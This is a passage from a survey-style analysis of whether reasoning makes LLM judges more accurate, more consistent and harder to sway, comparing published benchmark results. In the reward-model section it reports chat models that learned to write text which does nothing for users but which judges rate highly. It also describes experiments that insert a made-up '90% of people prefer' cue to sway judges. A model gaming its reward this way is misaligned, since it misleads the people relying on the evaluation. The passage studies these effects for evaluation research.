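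The JudgeLRM comparison changes the training method as well as the reasoning, since only the direct judges learned by imitation. RM-R1's full-data comparison has the same weakness, but its 9,000-item comparison doesn't, because both judges in it learned by imitation.

To see where the gains came from, Chen, Hu and colleagues also sorted the PandaLM items by the type of app the request suited and had a model rate how much reasoning each judgment needed. In entertainment and media, where 29% of judgments were rated as needing reasoning, the 7B JudgeLRM beat its direct counterpart by 4.5 points of F1. In office software, where only 7% were, it showed no gain. The other three groups fall in between, which supports the view that reasoning helps when a judgment requires it. But there are only five groups, and the ratings are doubtful. In one printed example, judging two solutions to x³ − 4x² +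 6x − 24 = 0 was rated as needing little reasoning on the grounds that x = 2 is plainly correct. In fact, the left-hand side is −20 at x = 2, and the only real solution is 4.

In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, training greatly reduced the advantage of reasoning when judges scored one answer at a time, but not when they compared two. Before training, Qwen3-8B matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training, it did so 90.0% and 94.8% of the time. When scoring single answers, the trained 8B judge reached an alpha of 0.799 with reasoning traces averaging 43 tokens and 0.893 with traces averaging 982. The 14B judge reached 0.878 without reasoning. Its larger size could explain some of its lead over the 8B judge with short traces, but the result fits the earlier suspicion that a brief comment can be worse than none.

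DeepSeek's own reward models are an exception, and they show that a judge trained to reason before scoring can still do worse than one that scores directly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes its own principles and critiques before scoring. In results collected in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it scored 62.2 on PPE, a large benchmark that combines human preferences with answers known to be right or wrong. A direct scorer of the same size, listed as trained on the same number of preference pairs, scored 67.5. Voting over 32 samples raised DeepSeek-GRM only to 65.2.

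### How far problem solving carries over

J1 is Meta's family of reasoning judges, and its results show most clearly how much practice at solving problems helps a model judge. Whitehouse and colleagues created pairs of answers with known verdicts without using human raters. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was an attempt that reached the wrong result. For 17,000 chat requests, a model altered each request and answered the altered version, producing a plausible but worse answer to the original. They then trained ordinary Llama models on these pairs by reinforcement learning.

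The table compares the percentage accuracy of J1 with that of the distilled R1 models built from the same Llama models. FollowBenchEval tests whether answers obey several instructions at once. On this benchmark and JudgeBench, a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders of the answers.

| Judge | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
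|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| Distilled R1 8B | 59.4 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 85.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| Distilled R1 70B | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

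Some of the skill carries over without any training aimed at judging. On RM-Bench, the distilled 70B model scored 11.3 points higher than ordinary Llama, and J1 scored 13.2 points higher. On PPE's correctness items, the distilled model gained 5.4 points and J1 gained 7.2. J1 gained far more than the distilled model on RewardBench and FollowBenchEval. On JudgeBench, the distilled model did slightly worse than ordinary Llama.

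There are three reasons to discount J1's lead somewhat. The team chose which version of J1 to keep by its accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained J1 on both orders of every pair, which helps on tests that require the same verdict in both orders. For the 8B model, average accuracy over the two orders on JudgeBench rose only from about 55% to 57%, while the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 32% to 42%. Finally, no version of J1 was trained on the same pairs to give a verdict without reasoning, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training data.

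The most disappointing results are in the first column, which is based on real people's preferences between chatbot answers. At 70B, neither R1's traces nor training as a judge changed accuracy by even half a point. People's preferences may be too varied for a judge to do much better, although R1 scored 68.0.

RM-R1 provides a second test, because Chen, Li and colleagues applied judge training both to ordinary Qwen models and to ones distilled from R1. At all three sizes, the distilled models scored higher on RM-Bench and lower on RMB. At 32B they scored 83.9 against 79.1 on RM-Bench and 69.8 against 73.0 on RMB, and at 7B they trailed on RMB by 11.3 points. Earlier practice at problem solving still affected the models after judge training, helping on the benchmark that demands the most reasoning and hurting elsewhere.

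This may explain why R1 can be a strong judge in J1's comparison but a weak one in Larionov and colleagues' comparison. Choosing between two answers, one of which is wrong, is close to what R1 learned to do. Matching the score a professional would give a translation also requires knowledge of how strict professionals are, which training on maths does not teach.

### Learning to reason like a human rater

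Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, tried to teach reasoning models to score translations as professional raters do. These raters often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They mark each error as minor, major or critical and add up the penalties, usually 1, 5 and 25 points respectively. A translation with one major and two minor errors would score −7.

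Without special training, the reasoning models did significantly worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in nearly half of the settings tested. They tended to find errors in translations that human raters had marked as error-free, as R1 did in the trace about "his little translation".

The researchers turned the human MQM annotations for about 12,000 translations into short traces, each listing the errors with their severity and then working out the score. They fine-tuned three reasoning models on these traces and called the method ThinMQM. The table gives average agreement with human raters on newer translations, combining how well a judge ranks whole translation systems and single passages.

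| Model | Before | After ThinMQM |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 64.9 | 70.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.3 | 72.2 |

The reasoning became about 35 times shorter, and rating 1,000 English–German translations with the 32B model took 40 seconds instead of 12 minutes. According to Zhan and colleagues, the main improvement was that the scores came to resemble human ones, especially for translations with no errors. This is good evidence that the models had been scoring by an unsuitable standard, which training could correct. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the study has no judge trained on the same annotations to give only a score. xCOMET, an older system that scores translations without written reasoning, reached 71.9 after training on far more human ratings. On a new set of Hindi–Chinese translations, though, ThinMQM's 32B model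 ranked single passages clearly better than a version of xCOMET, with a Kendall's tau of 0.574 against 0.478.

Most human ratings come without a list of errors to turn into a trace. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore had models guess how the rater might have reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b wrote 16 traces for each text, and the researchers kept the first that ended in the human's score. They then fine-tuned an 8B reasoning model on the traces and scores for eight rating tasks covering stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers.

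Training on R1's reasoning traces raised the average Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the scores alone gave 0.191, no better than no training. The traces helped most with judging the complexity of short stories, where tau rose from 0.177 to 0.463. Tau fell only for how engaging a story is, from 0.275 to 0.048. Engagement may be the most subjective of the eight qualities, which could explain the drop, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect a shortage of good training data.

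The comparison with score-only training is not quite fair, because the score-only model had to drop its habit of reasoning first and learned all the tasks together, while the others learned one task each. A matching score also doesn't mean that a trace resembles the rater's reasoning. On a five-point scale, a model that picked scores at random would match the rater's score at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. The traces may be useful arguments for a score even if nobody gave the score for those reasons.

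The traces also helped without any fine-tuning. The researchers had a model condense them into clearer instructions and more detailed descriptions of each score, then added these to the prompts of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. With instructions from R1's traces, the four judges' average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361, well above that of the fine-tuned 8B model. Anyone who rates texts with a commercial model can do this. Part of what a judge gains from training may be information that a better rubric could provide.

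### Judges that train other models

Serving as a reward model is a harder test for a judge than a fixed benchmark, because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Two 2026 studies compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score directly in this role, and got opposite results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores, used these judges to reward three small chat models in training, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the chat models' responses. With judges of any size that scored directly, without reasoning first, the chat models' scores from the judge used to train them climbed towards the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too.

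This result is weaker evidence for reasoning than it appears, because the models had learned to write text that did nothing for the user but that LLM judges rated very highly. GPT-4.1 also rated it highly, though it had no part in the training. The advantage also disappeared when the reasoning judges were trained on verdicts alone, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces. A judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, in which case a model trained to score well with that judge would also score well with the one it copied.

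Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing. Their reference judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts. Training a model to judge again made a large difference. The 4B reasoning judge matched the reference 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's traces, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct ones at every size.

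Yet the direct judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference. With each writer measured at its best point, the average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two out of three contests. In a separate test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how good a writer it would train.

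Raychev and colleagues caution that reasoning may not be the cause, because the direct judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the direct judges' writers in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories by a direct judge's writer opened with the same line, which few readers would consider better writing.

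In both studies, the reference judge gave higher ratings to models trained by judges of its own kind. gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring, rated the models trained by reasoning judges higher, while the Reddit judge, which scores directly, rated the writers trained by direct judges higher. Neither study had people rate the results, so neither can establish which kind of judge trains better models.

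## Whether reasoning makes scores more consistent

A judge that ranks models for a leaderboard or rewards a model in training gives thousands of verdicts that nobody reads. Its users mostly assume that a second run would come out about the same. That assumption covers several properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others:

- It gives a summary the same score when it scores it again.
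- It prefers the same answer when the two answers swap places in the prompt.
- Its preferences fit a single ranking, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z.
- The answer it scores higher is the one it picks in a head-to-head comparison.

Reasoning could plausibly make verdicts more consistent when the order of the answers is swapped, because a judge that checks each answer against the source has grounds for its verdict that don't depend on the order. Across repeat runs, reasoning could make scores more or less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that an explanation narrows the judgment distribution within a run, but the next run produces a different explanation, which may lead to a different score.

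### Scoring the same text again

Early LLM judges were inconsistent. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries repeatedly, giving the score first and its reasons afterwards. GPT-4's repeated scores agreed with each other less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587) than different human raters' scores did (0.659).

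In 2025, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three newer judges, running each three times with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the judge labels a summary as faithful to its source or not. The table shows alpha across the three runs on SummaC and MT-Bench, and percentage accuracy on SummaC. Accuracy gives equal weight to the faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

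| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The two models trained to reason were much more consistent than Llama on both tasks. But Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs for only 61.3% of items, and no judge reached the usual threshold of 0.8 on either task.

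Qwen3 may be more consistent simply because it is a better judge. The models differ in much more than reasoning, and those with higher alphas were also more accurate. Llama's accuracy on SummaC was not far from chance, and a judge that can barely tell good summaries from bad ones has little basis for giving the same verdict each time.

In a further test that kept the model fixed, Haldar and Hockenmaier prompted each judge to think step by step before giving its SummaC label, and alpha hardly changed. It fell from 0.326 to 0.322 for Llama and by about 0.01 for the other two models. Llama's result is the most informative because the other two already reason without being prompted.

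The reasoning models weren't more consistent on every measure. On SummEval, all three judges had low alphas for fluency, and Llama's was the highest. Alpha's correction for chance may partly explain these results, because it penalises judges that give nearly everything the same score. Reasoning was also associated with less consistent scores in the results on learners' essays and maths grading.

There is no good evidence that reasoning by itself makes a judge repeat its scores more reliably. The missing experiment is simple and would have a hybrid model score the same texts several times with reasoning on and several times with it off.

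### Lowering the temperature and voting

The obvious way to stop a judge from changing its score is to turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0. For a judge that scores without reasoning first, this gives the same score that would win a vote over a very large number of sampled runs, so one run is enough.

At temperature 0, a judge that reasons first writes a single reasoning trace by choosing the most likely token at each step. The score at the end of that trace may not be the one that most traces would reach, so voting over several sampled traces can give a different and better score.

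Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote beat a single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but it seems to have been harmless, since the losses were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. Voting still did better than no sampling, as one would expect for the two reasoning models. Llama's 3-point gap between the two methods is harder to explain, because its prompt asked for a bare number.

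Voting has a limit that a little arithmetic makes clear. If a judge is right about an item with probability *p* on each run, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a single judgment has an 80% chance of being right, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 35% of the time. Voting strengthens the judge's existing tendency, so it reduces random errors but makes systematic errors more frequent.

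In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict for the question.

Consistency varied sharply by question. About 3% of verdicts went against the majority on 14 of the questions, compared with about 24% on the other 15. A vote of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but on the less consistent questions even 50 votes weren't enough to reach that level. When a judge's verdicts are split almost evenly, it has hardly any preference for more votes to reveal, and recording a tie would be more accurate.

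At temperature 0, the share of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to small numerical variations in OpenAI's service. Position bias may also explain some of the seemingly random instability in this study. The order of the two answers was random in each run of the main experiment, and presumably in this one too, so a judge that always chose the first answer shown would appear to favor each answer about half the time. The verdicts on one question did split evenly at temperature 0.

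Neither of these models was trained to reason, but Yagubyan also tested them on ten of the questions using a second prompt with different wording and step-by-step instructions. The second prompt generally made the verdicts less stable, and across both judges it changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Because the wording and the instructions changed together, the step-by-step instructions may not have caused these differences.

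Lowering the temperature is also becoming less useful for making scores consistent. A reasoning judge writes hundreds of tokens before its score, and one different token early on can change the rest of its reasoning, so small numerical variations have more chances to affect the score. With models whose developers advise against setting the temperature at all, such as Anthropic's, users can in practice either rely on one run or pay for several.

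### Swapping the answers

The most thorough test of the other properties is SAGE, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced in December 2025. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers differ much less in quality.

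SAGE needs no human labels because it checks a judge's verdicts only against each other. Its first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Its second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose a judge compares three versions of the ferry summary, X, Y and Z, and in both orders prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Its instability is 0 because no pair is unstable, but its preferences are circular. Two verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking, such as the two between Z and X. Another judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z in both orders, but picks whichever comes first when it compares X with Z. Its instability is 0.33 because one of its three pairs is unstable, but changing one verdict gives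 the ranking X, Y, Z.

In practice, the second measure adds little to the first. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so a judge's violations per question must be at least 15 times its instability. On the hard set, DeepSeek-R1 had an instability of 0.396, which accounts for 5.9 of its 6.4 violations per question. For V3, instability accounts for 7.0 of 7.4. Circular preferences like those in the first example must therefore be fairly rare, and a judge whose verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped will usually also produce a coherent ranking.

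The table shows the instability (lower is better) of eight of the 13 judges, first when prompted to explain before giving a verdict, then when prompted to give only the verdict.

| Judge | Easy, explaining | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explaining | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.331 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.396 | 0.413 |
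| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

When the judges gave explanations, R1 was more consistent than V3 on both sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, was the most consistent. But Qwen3-235B Instruct, which is not trained to reason at length, beat R1 on both sets, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B Instruct slightly beat it on the hard set. Long reasoning therefore does not seem necessary for consistent scoring.

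The comparison of R1 with V3 also changes when V3 scores directly, without an explanation. V3's instability then fell to 0.129 on the easy set and 0.349 on the hard set. R1 was more stable than that on the easy set when it explained itself, but on the hard set it was less stable than direct V3 under either prompt. This comparison comes closest to testing whether reasoning before scoring helps, and the result depends on how different the judged answers are. Differences in the two models' training may matter as much as the reasoning trace.

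On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less steady without an explanation. On the hard set, seven became less steady and six became more steady. A judge's strength predicts the direction of the change less reliably than *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests. GPT-4o-mini was among the worst judges and improved by 17%. Qwen3-4B didn't change, while the larger Qwen3-30B became much less steady. Finding out whether an explanation steadies a particular judge requires testing that judge.

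In the same study, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to high made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing R1 with V3, because the model stays the same, but it doesn't test the model without reasoning, since even the low setting includes some.

Lowering the temperature did not reduce the instability caused by swapping the answers. For Qwen3-4B Instruct on the hard set, instability was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9. If random sampling were causing the changes, instability should have been lower at 0.1. Most of the changes must be a response to the order itself, which repeat runs in one order would not reveal.

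For SAGE's human baseline, twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions from each set. Their instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard one. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The baseline therefore measures disagreement between people as well as any inconsistency within each person. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears more consistent than this baseline, but the comparison can't show that it or any other judge is more consistent than one careful person.

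### Scores against choices

A judge that gives one answer a 7 and another an 8 should prefer the second when it sees them side by side, but often it doesn't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges' scores with their side-by-side choices, using the average of two scores from each judge for every answer. With explanations, R1's scores matched its choices on 67.9% of the easy pairs and 35.1% of the hard ones, and V3's matched on 53.1% and 20.2%. GPT-5-Chat, the best judge on both sets, reached 77.7% and 41.5%.

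The hard figures, 20% to 40%, look worse than chance. If a judge scored and chose at random and never called a tie, its scores would agree with its choices half the time. The lower rates must therefore come largely from ties, where the judge gives two answers the same score but picks a winner when it has to compare them.

Leaving out the explanation had no consistent effect on how often judges' scores matched their choices, although R1's lead over V3 might suggest that reasoning brings the two together. Without the explanation, V3's match rate rose to 58.3% on the easy set and 29.8% on the hard one. R1's fell to 64.4% on the easy set but rose to 37.8% on the hard one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose on both sets, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, fell on both.

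Yagubyan found the same mismatch and takes it as a sign that a forced choice can produce a winner where there is no difference. Across the 29 questions, the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. These gaps are probably not all noise. A single score varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, so with 50 runs per answer, two equally good answers would differ by only about 0.1 on average. The judges seem to have had slight preferences that single whole-number scores were too coarse to show.

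If so, the solution is a finer-grained score, such as the mean of the judgment distribution or an average of repeated scores, rather than more reasoning.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge may consistently give the wrong score. Norman and colleagues checked for this in 17 of their 21 judges by running each one three to five times at temperature 0, with the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-8B agreed with itself most, with an alpha of 0.992, yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.2%.

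They call this the consistency–bias paradox, but consistency and bias can coexist. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly across repeat runs and contradict itself on every pair when the answers were swapped. A high score on repeat runs can therefore hide a failure on swapped runs.

Swapping the order of the answers also provides more information about accuracy. If one of two answers is better and the judge's pick changes with the order, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Qwen3-8B's verdict changed 37% of the time on JudgeBench, so at least 18% of its verdicts there were wrong, which can be worked out without any labels. Across the 13 judges tested on SAGE, less stable judges also tended to make more errors on human-labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89.

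Norman and colleagues also measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the answer shown first. They predicted that three judges built to reason would stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. The distance was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2.

All three models were trained to reason, but the study had switched reasoning off, or nearly off, so the result doesn't show a failure of reasoning. Norman and colleagues say that their findings don't cover judges with reasoning on.

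This measure of bias is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. If a judge changes its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, favouring a position can move the share of wins for the response shown first at most about 0.095 away from one half, but Qwen3-8B's reported bias is 0.192. Ties could explain the difference, since they reduce the number of those wins without any bias, or the calculation may differ from the printed formula.

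A low bias value can also be misleading. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, presumably because its changes went in both directions and cancelled out. The rate of changed verdicts is the safer figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of pairs, well below the median of about 9%. DeepSeek V3.2 was close to the median at 8.8%, and GPT-5.4 was above it at 11.4%.

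The study doesn't list reasoning as suppressed for MiniMax M2.7 or gpt-oss-120b, so both probably reasoned. gpt-oss-120b changed only 5.2% of its verdicts after a swap and had an alpha of 0.947 across repeat runs, while MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest alpha of all 17 judges, 0.888. Two models are too few to show whether reasoning improves consistency, but their results suggest that it doesn't guarantee consistency after a swap or across repeat runs.

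All 21 judges have low kappas on MT-Bench, probably partly because of how they handle ties, so Qwen3-8B's poor result on JudgeBench is better evidence of wrong verdicts. Results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match there was 0.956, which should give a kappa of about 0.91 if chance agreement is one half. The reported kappa is 0.898, so without ties, the correction for chance explains nearly all of the gap between exact match and kappa.

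### Strict and lenient essay markers

Repeating runs and swapping answers may be unable to detect the largest differences between judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) audits 12 judges, treating them as exam boards treat human markers. The judges scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and the rest were in English.

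Individual judges were consistent, and one or two runs were usually enough to reach 0.80 on dependability, a measure of how reproducible a judge's scores are. But on the Brazilian essays, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. The judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a test of agreement based on correlation would have shown them as nearly interchangeable. A student near a pass mark could consistently pass with one judge and fail with another.

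Averaging more runs made the scores more stable without bringing them to human accuracy. A strict judge's average is still strict.

The audit also tested consistency between model versions, which matters to anyone who uses a judge for longer than a few weeks. It compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and every change of version shifted the average score, by up to 133 points. A school that tracked its students with such a judge could see a sudden decline caused entirely by an upgrade. During the study, the provider withdrew access to one of the 12 models.

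The judges answered in a short fixed format with a limit of 100 tokens, so they were in effect scoring directly. It is an open question whether long reasoning would bring the scores of strict and lenient judges closer together. The training results of Zhan and colleagues suggest that reasoning alone wouldn't, since their reasoning models found too many faults in translations until they were trained on human ratings.

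### Cheaper ways to make a judge steady

Reasoning improves consistency mainly when one answer is clearly better than the other, and in those comparisons other methods can achieve this with less computation. The simplest is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, which removes the effect of order from the final result for any judge. This takes two judgments per pair, whereas Qwen3-4B used more than six times as many tokens with reasoning as without it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. However, this method leaves some pairs undecided, and even the most consistent judges would leave a quarter of the pairs in SAGE's hard set undecided.

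Keeping the criteria fixed helps make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that judges change their standards to suit the answers, rewarding detail in one pair and brevity in the next. When the judge instead wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs of answers, instability fell by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%.

The rubric is a form of reasoning before scoring, but the judge writes it once and reuses it, so it stays the same for every pair. The gain from the rubric is about as large as R1's 15% lead over V3 on the hard set. Leaving out the explanation helped V3 more, cutting its instability by 25%.

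Combining several models gave smaller gains. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B had an instability of 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A panel of weaker models improved on its best member by 13% on the easy set and 4% on the hard one.

Debates between copies of one model mostly increased instability. For Qwen3-4B on the easy set, instability rose from 0.129 for verdicts without an explanation to 0.334 with debate. It fell only for Qwen3-30B on the hard set, from 0.649 without an explanation to 0.518 with debate, but a single Qwen3-30B giving an ordinary explanation had a lower instability of 0.413.

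Training can also make a judge more consistent, and here too reasoning isn't essential. The Qwen2.5-7B base model had an instability of 0.815 on the hard set. JudgeLRM-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, reduced this to 0.643. M-Prometheus-7B, an evaluator trained from the same base model on 480,000 examples of feedback and comparisons, reduced it to 0.528. The 3B version of JudgeLRM was less consistent than its base model.

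None of these methods corrects a judge that is consistently too strict. To correct this, Sunkavalli compared the judges' scores with a sample of human scores and adjusted for the difference. In the worst case, this cut the share of students wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. Human scores for 30 to 100 essays were enough to achieve most of the possible improvement. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each change of model detected four of the five shifts in severity, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

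## Whether reasoning protects a judge from misleading cues

A prompt can push a judge towards an answer without making that answer better, for example by claiming that most people prefer it, quoting an invented expert, or padding it to look thorough. Reasoning could help the judge ignore such cues by basing its verdict on a check of the answers, but it could also lead the judge to find reasons to agree with the cue. Two studies from 2025 seem to support opposite conclusions.

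### A made-up majority

Jayarao and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B kept its verdicts on 1,000 RewardBench items when they added one cue at a time. For the majority cue, they added a line after the two answers saying that 90% of people believed Assistant A (or B) was better. For the length cue, they had another model pad the worse answer with redundant sentences. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

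| Cue | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Made-up majority | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Author named (such as ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Author's social group named | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |

On average, reasoning made the judge more consistent under every cue. The exceptions in individual categories were small. With reasoning, the author's name swayed the judge slightly more in Chat and Chat Hard, and the author's social group swayed it about a tenth of a point more in Chat. The paper's caption calls these figures accuracy, but its text calls them consistency. Consistency fits better, since the judge scores 79% on Chat Hard with the majority cue and no reasoning, far above its 60% accuracy there without any cue.

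In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) used almost the same "90% of people" sentence, but always in favour of the wrong answer. Their prompt asked for a single letter, so the ordinary models scored directly, while DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model distilled from it reasoned first. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the cue was added, on four sets of 100 answer pairs labelled by human preference.

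| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 → 37 | 71 → 54 | 74 → 58 | 63 → 50 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 → 25 | 78 → 42 | 75 → 45 | 62 → 43 | 32.5 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 73 → 29 | 70 → 35 | 65 → 53 | 62 → 42 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 → 19 | 67 → 35 | 85 → 55 | 68 → 40 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76 → 65 | 72 → 65 | 79 → 72 | 65 → 61 | 7.3 |

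Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no better than others at resisting the majority on preference data. Their results favor reasoning more than this conclusion suggests, since R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets and the distilled model lost less than Llama on three. The conclusion depends on GPT-4o, which was the most resistant but has no reasoning counterpart in the study. Llama's figures need some caution, because on two sets its accuracy fell by more than the reported share of verdicts that changed, which is impossible.

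The reasoning models in both studies, then, usually did better than the models most closely related to them. This does not explain why R1 lost so much when Qwen3-4B seemed to lose so little.

### Few changed verdicts, many lost ones

The reason could be which answer the cue points to, but not how the cue is worded. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 pairs and changes its verdict 30% of the time when a cue contradicts it. The table shows what happens when the cue points to either answer at random and when it always points to the wrong one.

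| | Cue backs either answer | Cue backs the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts contradicted | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong verdicts contradicted | 10 | 0 |
| Changes from right to wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Changes from wrong to right | 3 | 0 |
| Verdicts kept | 85% | 76% |
| Accuracy after the cue | 71% | 56% |

The judge that keeps 85% of its verdicts loses 24 points of accuracy when every cue points to the wrong answer, so the 85% figure makes it look more robust than it is. Even in the first column, 12 of the 15 changes are losses. Jayarao and colleagues don't say which answer their majority favoured. If the favoured answer was chosen at random, their set-up resembles the first column, while the other study matches the second.

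When there are only two answers, the two measures together show how many right verdicts a judge lost:

right verdicts lost = (verdicts changed + fall in accuracy) / 2

On Emerton, R1 changed 38 verdicts in 100 and its accuracy fell by 36 points, from 73% to 37%, so it lost 37 right verdicts, half of those it had, and gained 1. This was its worst result and isn't typical, since it lost between 22% and 28% of its right verdicts on the other three sets. If the cue contradicted Qwen3-4B's verdict half the time, the model followed the cue in about 27% of those cases without reasoning and 16% with it, so the two studies' results are closer than they look.

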